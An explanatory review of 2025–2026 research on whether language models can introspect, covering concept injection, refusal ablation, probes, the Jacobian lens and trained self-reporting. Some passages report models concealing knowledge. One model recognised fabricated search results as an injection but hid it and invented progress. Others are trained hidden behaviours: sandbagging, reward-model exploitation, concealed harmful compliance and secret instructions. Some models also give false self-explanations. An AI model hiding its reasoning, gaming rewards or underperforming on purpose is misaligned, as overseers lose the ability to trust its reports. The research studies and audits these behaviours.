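Macar and colleagues tested released versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of post-training to find out which stage makes the difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good responses, the model gave many false alarms and could not tell the two kinds of trial apart. It could after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one.

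The researchers then trained their own copies from the supervised version:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Imitating the better responses | −13.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

The ability to discriminate seems to depend on the contrast between better and worse responses, since training on imitation of the same better responses didn't produce it. The subject of the training examples mattered much less. Every category of data produced some of this ability when used alone, and the researchers could leave out any one category without losing it.

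Models never encounter planted concepts in training, so, as Lindsey pointed out, a mechanism that detects them must have developed for some other purpose. The gates suggest that preference training may teach a model to answer "no" by default to doubtful questions and to give up that default when there is enough evidence against it. A planted vector might then count as evidence, even though nothing in training resembled it.

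### Weakening the trained denial

Developers often train assistants not to claim thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also suppresses correct reports. They tested the idea through refusal. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, and an experimenter can remove whatever part of the activations points that way:

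new activations = old activations − (old activations · r) r

where r is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction. In Gemma, this raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. The share of trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The researchers saw similar results in four other models. Detection also rose substantially when they trained models to affirm that they have thoughts and internal states.

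Removing refusal may have changed little except Gemma's readiness to say "yes". Sensitivity was about 1.8 after the removal. If it was the same before, the sensitivity formula predicts a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for the earlier detection rate of 10.8 per cent, close to the 0 per cent the researchers measured. On this reading, Gemma had the information all along but reported it only when the evidence was very strong. The calculation assumes that removing refusal left the evidence unchanged, which may not be true. Some evidence carriers predicted detection less well afterwards, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the model may have begun to use other channels.

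In another experiment, the researchers trained a single vector to make Gemma give correct "yes" and "no" answers. It raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on concepts that were not in the vector's training data, without adding false alarms. The vector was the same on every trial, so it could not indicate which trials contained a concept. It must have helped the model use information it already had.

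Removing refusal affects models' reports of planted thoughts and also how readily they attribute minds. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, Keeling (2026) found that safety fine-tuning makes models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, animals and natural objects. Removing the refusal direction reversed this. The change didn't impair the models' theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want.

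A model that denies having an injected thought may therefore be following a broad habit about which things have minds, without checking its own state. But a model altered to remove that habit attributes minds more readily, so its "yes" is not necessarily more trustworthy than its earlier "no". The false-alarm rate of 7.3 per cent is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only trials without an injected vector. It would be useful to ask the altered Gemma the unusual questions that Lederman and Mahowald put to Qwen.

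### How easily a probe finds the information

Researchers often show that a model holds information by training a probe to read it from the activations. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how much such a result means. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and added a vector to the activations at one of them. The model then had to identify that sentence. The researchers considered only the scores it gave to the numbers 1 to 9, so it could not answer that nothing had happened. They also trained a probe to identify the same sentence from the activations at the position where the model was about to answer.

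The researchers repeated the test on versions saved during pretraining, the stage that produces a base model:

| Version of the model | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Base models fail at the yes-or-no question partly because they say "yes" too often. A choice between nine sentences avoids that problem, and chance is then one in nine, or 11.1 per cent. Early in training, the information was easy to find, but the model did not use it. By the end of base training, the model could report it well, even without post-training.

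The probe also did better than chance on untrained networks, identifying the altered sentence 37.2 per cent of the time when the weights were still at their random starting values. In a separate test, without instructions or a question, Rubin and colleagues used a stronger vector and read the activations 256 tokens after the list. The probe was still right 21.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10.9 per cent when they had altered nothing. A random network has no knowledge of itself, so a successful probe can't show that a network has any. The activations at later positions depend on the earlier ones, so a large enough disturbance remains detectable whether or not the network has learned to use it.

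The model's score of 89.6 per cent also depends on favourable conditions. The researchers used a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector and added it at layer 0, the first layer, because this combination gave the finished model its best results. When they added a vector of the same relative strength at layer 6, the model was right only 37.7 per cent of the time. At the first layer, the model may have processed the vector much like a strange word in the text.

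### Eight models that reported nothing

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, combined a probe with stricter tests of the model's answers. While the model processed questions from ordinary benchmarks, he altered its residual stream, an attention head or a single feature, depending on the test, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. He compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. He also used two other controls, random disturbances meant to disrupt the model's output about as much as the real ones and a copy of the model that saw only the visible text.

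Ferrara measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score for "something changed" than a randomly chosen sham run. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 11,216 pairs of runs on eight open-weight models, the AUROC was 0.5007. With so many trials, he could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points.

The null result doesn't seem to come from a faulty test. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with vectors it had not seen in training. The information was also present in the models without this fine-tuning. In the two he probed, a simple classifier recognised altered runs with 95.8 and 75.0 per cent accuracy at the point of the change, and made no errors on new examples in deeper layers. He concludes that the models fail to turn the internal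 state into words.

The random networks weaken that conclusion because they show that a probe can succeed even when a model has nothing to report. The missing step could therefore be either recognising the change or putting it into words. One model's own output provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, but its confidence in that answer was lower when Ferrara had altered its activations. This confidence distinguished altered runs from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. The change had therefore affected part of the output, though not the part that a user would read as a report. Even this could be a side effect, because a disturbance that lowered the model's confidence in every answer would produce the same result.

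Ferrara's results show at most that small models don't usually report changes of this type without special training. His own conclusion, that current open-weight models can't introspect on such changes, is too broad. His models had between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, while Macar and colleagues got their main results from models with 27 billion or more, although they also removed refusal from other models as small as 8 billion. The layer at which the vector is added may matter too. Ferrara's main comparison across depths ran from layer 8 to layer 31, and Rubin and colleagues found that a model's success can more than double when the vector is added at a different layer.

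### A year of replications

By the end of 2026, the published experiments had used different models, prompts, layers and injection strengths, which made their results hard to compare. Shiller, writing for the research organisation Eleos AI, reproduced existing experiments on a wide range of models. He examined the relationship between accurate answers and denials of mental states that stem from a model's identity as an AI. He also tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection.

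Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like a model's access to its own states and generally weaken the case for introspection, although a definite answer isn't yet possible. Trained denial can hide an ability that a model has, so a low detection rate doesn't show that the ability is missing. But removing the denial with a prompt or an intervention may also make the model claim things that aren't true, as Llama did when it reported injected thoughts in 97 per cent of the trials where none had been injected.

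His verdict depends partly on his stated assumption that we shouldn't take introspection for granted as a likely result of the way developers now train language models. If that is right, a simpler explanation that covers most of the results is a good reason to doubt the rest. Someone who expected training to produce introspection could interpret the same results as a weak ability hidden by a strong habit of denial.

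## The small part of a model's processing that it can put into words

The experiments on planted concepts tested whether a model can notice interference with its activations, but not which parts of its ordinary processing it can describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question. It identifies the J-space, a small set of internal representations that Claude models use both when they report a thought and when they follow an instruction to hold one in mind. The paper's experiments cover text-to-thought and thought-to-text in the same models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

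### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an earlier layer's vector as if it came from the last layer. In early layers this often gives nonsense, because the later layers change how the vector encodes information as well as adding to it. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for this with a matrix, J, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects the last layer:

J = average over prompts, t and t′ of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(earlier layer, t)

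Here h is the residual-stream vector, t is a token's position, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The fraction is a derivative, the change in the last layer's vector per unit of change in the earlier layer's vector. Both vectors are lists of thousands of numbers, so the derivative is a table with an entry for each pair of numbers, one from each vector. If raising the third number in the earlier vector by 0.01 raises the seventh number in the last vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian, which gives the Jacobian lens its name.

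The method depends on averaging over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. In a question about capitals, a representation of France makes the model more likely to say "Paris". Over many unrelated passages, effects specific to one context should mostly cancel out and leave a general tendency to say "France", either now or later.

To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J and then do what the model does at its last layer:

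word scores = W × norm(J × h)

The function norm rescales the vector, and W, the model's own matrix, then turns it into one score per token. The highest-scoring tokens form a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say at some point.

These words need not be predictions of the next token. When Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reports a test of a similar prompt on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first from layers 22 to 24.

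In Claude, the lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. After that, they show fairly abstract concepts until the last few layers, where they become predictions of the next token.

The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, called a lens vector. There are more lens vectors than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space part of an activation as the closest match they can build by adding positive amounts of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. This part never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

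Even 25 is too high a count of the separate thoughts the J-space can contain, because several lens vectors may express the same idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present in the lens at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

### Holding something in mind

Lindsey's aquarium experiment showed that a model can represent a word on instruction while writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to see what such a representation contains. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" at many layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. Words for the mental task, such as "imagine" and "focused", also appeared. None of this affected the copied sentence.

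The model could also calculate while copying, without writing out any steps. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, "arithmetic" appeared in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven".

The model had much less control when it had to keep a concept out of mind. When the prompt didn't mention a concept, the concept almost never appeared in the lens. When the model was told that the concept was irrelevant, the concept appeared on some trials, though far fewer than when the model was told to concentrate on it. Telling the model "don't think about" the concept worked even less well, and the concept appeared about as often as when the prompt merely mentioned it.

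Naming a concept or a sum in the prompt, without any instruction, made it appear in the lens on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it added only a little. Some of what looks like obedience is therefore probably priming. The clearest evidence of control is that, in every model, a concept appeared less when the prompt called it irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned it.

When the model failed to suppress a concept, the lens often also showed a reaction. Across 40 concepts the model was told not to think about, words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93 per cent of trials and "damn" on 82 per cent. In the base model, the figures were 17 and 30 per cent. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they haven't shown that the failure caused the words. The instruction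 to suppress a thought might produce them however well the model does.

Another experiment suggests that the model needs the J-space to obey some instructions. Dehaene and Naccache describe it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. The model received a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the earlier part of the J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to name France when it was supposed to name a different country.

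### From the J-space to a report

To test thought-to-text, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and exchanged two lens readings:

new activations = old activations + V × (swapped readings − original readings)

V contains the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and the readings are how much of each vector is in the activations. Swapping the readings changes nothing else in the activations. After the swap, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

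This shows that changing the J-space can change a report, but a change elsewhere might work equally well. The researchers therefore made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part had a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. Variance goes with the square of length, so this part was about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25). They then repeated the swap in 14 categories, such as countries and animals, and counted how often the new item reached the model's five most likely answers:

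| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens readings held at their normal values | 0% |

The 59 and 5 per cent figures compare the effects of directions after the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same length, so they don't show the natural size of those effects. The rescaling enlarged the J-space part relative to the remainder. The last row is also less informative than it looks, because near the end of the network the lens vector for "Rugby" is almost the same as the direction that makes the model say "Rugby". Holding that vector's reading fixed at every layer therefore comes close to preventing the model from saying "Rugby".

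Gurnee and colleagues got similar results when they injected a thought. They added the lens vector for "lightning" while the model read a question about whether it detected an injected thought. The model wrote "lightning" only at the point in its reply where it had to name the thought. Across 100 concepts, it named the right one in most trials. Adding the remainder of a concept vector instead produced few such reports, even at several times the strength.

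These reports depended on a small group of attention heads that carry J-space content from earlier tokens to later ones. When the researchers switched off the most specialised 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers, the model reported an injected concept 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce the rate. These heads could plausibly carry the information for any answer about what the model was thinking a moment ago.

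### A count that appears on request

A model can use information that is absent from the J-space. Some text breaks its lines at a fixed width, and to continue it properly, a model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 such passages with three different tasks. They also ran each task with a swap that turned every lens reading for a number in the forties into one for the matching number in the sixties. For one passage, the results were:

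| Task | Number words in the lens | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Breaks the line at about the right column | No change |
| Give the number of characters in the line | At 20 positions | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | At more than 20 positions | F | S |

An exact swap would have changed 46 to 66, so the edit was slightly imprecise, but "S" is still the right first letter for any number in the sixties. The pattern held across 11 passages.

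The first row is the most important for thought-to-text. The model behaved as if it had a count of the line's length, but the count was not in the format that its reports draw on, and changing that format did not affect the line break. The count appeared in the J-space when a question called for it, and only then could the model report it or work out its first letter.

The same thing happened with grammar. When a passage called for an adjective next, the model predicted one, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. It did appear when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

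But these results don't show that the model was reporting the count it uses to break lines. It may have counted the characters again, by another method, because the question asked for a number. Any reader of the passage could do that, so the answer "46" isn't evidence of privileged access. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space. To find out whether the model was reporting the original count, someone would have to alter the count that controls the line break and see whether the reported number also changes.

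The timing of the question may also matter. Here, the model already had instructions on what to report while it was processing the text. A user who asks "Why did you break the line there?" asks afterwards, and the count may never have been in the J-space. The model would then have to recover the count from earlier activations outside the J-space or invent a reason.

### Spanish, French and automatic skills

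Information can also be in the J-space without affecting what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named its language, and swapped the lens readings for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the accompanying question. When asked for the language, the model now answered "French". Its answer for a famous author who wrote in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc.

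Yet the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, but the swap affected only the tasks in which the model had to name the language or reason from it.

I'm reluctant to treat this as a complete separation.

The researchers changed only the question's tokens, so the passage was still in Spanish and the model could have picked up the language from it. The line-wrapping experiment doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers made the swap at every position.

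In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the heaviest removal, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider, fell almost to zero. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working. They suggest that the written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

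Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, compare this division with human cognition. The theory holds that most brain processes run unconsciously and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. They call the discovery of the J-space a landmark in consciousness research, but stress that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events. They point out that people can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking and often invent explanations for the rest. Language models seem to them to have a similar limit, and they cite Claude's false account of how it adds, but they say the parallel isn't yet well documented.

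### Available words that stay unsaid

The model could put any representation in the J-space into words, but it might not do so. Gurnee and colleagues first found which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its reply with the option it had rejected. Immediately after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. In 88 per cent of cases, the model still argued for the rejected option, and it never switched to defending its own preference.

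In another case, an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results. The model's reply did not mention them and described invented research progress instead. Someone reading only the reply could not have known that the model had identified the results as a trick. So a model may give a user a confabulation even when the thought is available for it to report.

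### What the lens can miss

The most obvious objection is that the researchers built the lens from effects on what a model says, so its vectors were bound to influence the model's words. *J-Space* makes this point about the link with verbal reports. It also applies to the contrast between 59 and 5 per cent, because the researchers split the directions by how much they tend to influence those words.

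The objection has less force against the experiments on reasoning, where the swapped word is not the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. In 90 questions of this kind, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 61 per cent of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28 per cent of the time. The rate for the remainder fell to 6 per cent when the researchers held the intermediate concept's lens readings fixed, and this time doing so did not block the answer itself. The construction of the lens did not guarantee these results.

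Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who also reviewed the work, accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) cites the representations' dense connections as evidence of one. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read and write J-space patterns as ordinary patterns. But the reviewers note that a method for finding influential vectors will tend to find well-connected ones, even if each exerts its influence through a different route.

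The lens is also limited to single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and it could miss a concept that has no short name. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't report the concept. The line-wrapping case is stronger evidence because the same lens did show the count when the model was asked for it.

Gurnee and colleagues partly overcame the limit with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they collected passages that naturally lead up to the word and averaged the model's activations just before the word appeared. With this lens, they could read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" whole, and it worked about equally well for intermediate concepts of one to four tokens. The lens has its own faults, such as sometimes showing the final answer too early.

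The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", the model could be making a correct inference or three separate associations. In his review, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguishes finding the variables in a computation from finding the algorithm that connects them. He places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first category.

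When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively deeper layers. A model that could report these values would describe its intermediate results accurately, but it wouldn't explain how it got 21 from 4 and 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku got this kind of question wrong when asked how it added 36 and 59. If the method of adding never enters the J-space, the model may be able to report the result but have only a textbook procedure to explain it with.

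Researchers could use the lens to test such explanations by swapping 21 for another number during the calculation, then asking the model for its intermediate steps. If it gave the new number, the explanation would depend on what had happened inside the model. If it still gave 21, it had probably worked the sum out again from the prompt.

Nanda is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and his team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. One difference was that on some Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which makes it harder to tell whether the model was reasoning in two steps. He expects the lens to miss important things and produce false positives, and recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses.

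His team also found a possible exception to the rule that the lens shows only variables. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and one meaning "what does this mean" seemed to become active on ambiguous sentences and to affect how the model processed them. The token might be a readable label for an operation, though the evidence is preliminary and the label would not describe the operation's steps.

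### Training what a model would say

If a model reasons with representations of things it could say, changing what it would say might change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?", and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They trained it only on these reflections, not on its behaviour in the tasks, and never asked it to reflect in the later tests.

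In one test, the model had to summarise its progress after a transcript in which an agent failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in the lens, and removing 176 lens vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, with hidden instructions to deceive users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but removing such vectors reversed only part of the drop.

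Nanda likes the technique but considers it weak evidence for the account of the J-space, because researchers could also have arrived at it from other theories of how models work. The model was trained to state principles it should consider, not to put its thoughts into text, and nobody checked whether those reflections described what it had been computing when the researchers interrupted it.

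## Training models to report on themselves

Developers could train models to describe their own processing, but they would need correct descriptions to train on. If they graded explanations by how sensible they looked, a model would learn to give plausible explanations, whether or not they were true. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it "carried the 1" to add 36 and 59 is false, but it would get full marks, so the model would learn to repeat it.

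To get correct answers, researchers can plant a fact in the model and ask about it, measure the model's internals with interpretability tools, or change something and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Belinda Li's essay *Introspective Interpretability* describes two remaining problems. First, models can often guess the answer. For example, it is obvious that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of". Second, training a model to explain itself also changes the model, so an explanation that was correct at the start of training may be wrong by the end.

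Slightly outdated answers may still be usable, which would make the second problem less serious than it sounds. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. A trained model's explanations often matched its own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models it had learned to explain. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the model's behaviour as it changed.

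### Finding an altered sentence

An added vector is the simplest thing to ask a model about. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, began by showing that yes-or-no questions were useless for this in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a vector made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount whether they asked about an injected thought or about humans breathing underwater. They therefore asked the model which of ten numbered sentences they had altered with a concept vector, a test that Rubin and colleagues later adapted.

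To train the models, they chose the altered sentence at random each time and minimised

loss = −log(probability the model gives to the correct number)

The loss is about 2.3 when the model gives the correct number a probability of 10 per cent, and about 0.1 at 90 per cent. These are the results, averaged over all the layers and strengths they tested:

| Model | Correct before training | Correct after training |
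|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Chance is 10 per cent. The two larger models already got every answer right at their best combination of layer and strength, so training mainly let them succeed in more settings. Variety in training also helped, as the smallest model reached only 28.2 per cent when the vector always entered at the same layer, and 14.9 per cent with random noise instead of concept vectors.

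Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the models could say which of two sentences had received the stronger vector, a task they hadn't been trained on. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2 to 52.2 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, though the researchers count the rise as generalisation. Its accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9 to 100 per cent, which is better evidence, although choosing the best of many settings makes any model look better. The larger models gained no more than four percentage points on average and stayed below 50 per cent.

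Training can also improve models' answers to Lindsey's original question. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at reporting planted concepts from 0.4 to 85 per cent, including concepts it had not seen in training. The model gave no false alarms in 60 control trials, though with so few trials the true rate could still be about 5 per cent. Learning to report this kind of disturbance is still some way from being able to explain a calculation, which involves no disturbance.

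### Learning from interpretability experiments

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used interpretability tools to produce the correct answers. The researchers ran experiments on a model whose weights they kept fixed, then trained a copy of it to predict the results. They used three kinds of question:

- What sort of text activates a given feature? The answer might be "city names".
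- What would the model say if part of its activations changed? For example, the researchers ran "Paris is the capital of" with some activations from "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether the answer changed to Italy.
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the line "Hint: B"? This requires no access to the network, because the researchers can run the model with and without the hint.

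To test for privileged access, they trained a different model on the same questions. These are the shares of fully correct predictions about Qwen3-8B:

| Model making the predictions | Changed activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained copy of Qwen did better than Llama on both. The result also depends on which other model the researchers use for comparison. In describing the features of Llama 3.1 8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0. The advantage on features therefore seems to come from similar internal representations, and being the same model adds nothing measurable.

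A model explaining features receives a vector from the network being explained, so an unrelated model must first learn to translate between that network's representations and its own. This may be why Llama 3.1 8B learned to explain its own features so much faster than Qwen did. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, Llama had reached 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen had reached 35 per cent of its final score.

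Translation can't explain the 25-percentage-point gap on the hint questions, because they contain no vectors. The copy of Qwen may instead have computed the answer it would give without the hint, much as the models in *Looking Inward* may have simulated their own answers.

The training carried over only modestly from features to whole activations, which are what a user would want explained. The researchers scored a description by how well it predicted where else in a text the activation would be strong. The trained Llama scored 49.7, and an untrained copy scored 43.3 when the researchers kept the best of its five attempts.

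### Making models admit what they have learned

Researchers can also fine-tune a behaviour into a model and train the model to describe it. *Introspection Adapters* did this with hundreds of variants of Llama 3.3 70B. One variant mentioned tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors when asked to fix spelling. The researchers then trained a single adapter on all the variants together:

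original model + change that installs behaviour + shared adapter → description of that behaviour

Every variant uses the same adapter, so the information about which behaviour a variant has must come from the variant itself. In a second stage, the researchers used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over invented ones.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours they have learned not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, which included the right behaviour 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next-best tool. Without an investigator, 50 of the 56 models described their behaviour correctly at least once.

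The adapter was better at revealing models' habits than the reasons or conditions behind them. One model, which had learned to exploit the biases of a reward model (a system that scores responses during training), reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. But it never said that it was trying to get high scores. The adapter also revealed that seven of nine models would comply with harmful requests, but not that the requests had to be in code.

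False alarms are a serious weakness. The adapter tends to make a model claim some of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when the model has none of them. In one test, models that deliberately underperformed reported doing so in 33.0 per cent of responses, but comparable models that did not deliberately underperform made the same claim in 15.8 per cent. An investigator could use such a report as a lead, but would need to confirm it by observing the model's behaviour.

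The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that the original model already had. Most questions people would like to ask a model about itself concern behaviours of this kind. Models described two of them in 8 and 10 per cent of responses, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the researchers installed the same behaviours afterwards.

Very small adapters worked surprisingly well. In Qwen3-14B, one of the simplest possible adapters, applied to a single layer, achieved 68.9 per cent of the full version's performance. Even one fixed vector more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. A fixed vector can't store hundreds of descriptions, so the models probably already held much of the information and needed only a small change to report it. The researchers don't claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

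Plunkett and colleagues also trained models to report behaviour the researchers had installed, namely the preferences of 100 imaginary characters. They gave the models the correct preference weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, the reports accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation in the weights, up from 29 per cent.

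This doesn't necessarily mean the models gained better access to their preferences. The correct answers were random, so training on them may have taught the models to stop relying on common sense about condos and refrigerators. However, their reports also improved for preferences the researchers had not installed, where common sense should be a better guide, so this explanation fits that improvement less well.

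### Networks that read another network's activations

Another approach leaves the model alone and trains a second network to translate its activations into text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations. They take a vector, v, from the model under study and add it to the oracle's own vector, h, at a placeholder token, after rescaling v to the length of h:

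new h = h + |h| × (v / |v|)

The oracle is given an activation, followed by a question in plain language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" Its training set had about a million examples. Some asked about the model's system prompt, and others asked yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest had the oracle predict the words just before or after the activation's position in the text, which requires no labels.

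Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that concealed information. Versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that it had been trained to conceal, and the oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best alternative. The oracles still missed the secret word in most cases, but the results are impressive because the oracles had never been trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

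A correct answer from an oracle can also be misleading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and use that text to answer. If asked whether a model considers a film review positive, the oracle could recover the review and judge it for itself. Its answer would then show what the review said without showing how the model judged it. This objection applies less to the secret words because they did not appear in the text.

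Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a reader without any questions and answers. One network, the verbaliser, describes an activation in words. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

activation h → description → rebuilt activation ĥ

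reward = −(average squared difference between h and ĥ)

Both networks start as copies of the model under study, and the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that training was unstable when it began from exact copies, so the researchers first trained both networks on activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The verbaliser then writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation most accurately.

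These readers have had some success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an AI agent investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and the agent outperformed the baselines, in some cases without seeing the model's training data. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies such as "king − man + woman". The descriptions usually named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. The same reader also worked, without further training, on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model.

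But a description can identify an activation without describing it well, as a number plate identifies a car. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early version whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. The paper also cites evidence that publicly released readers mostly summarise the input and rely heavily on made-up quotations from it. One model's reconstructor could use descriptions written for another model, though less accurately, as we would expect if the descriptions were largely about the text.

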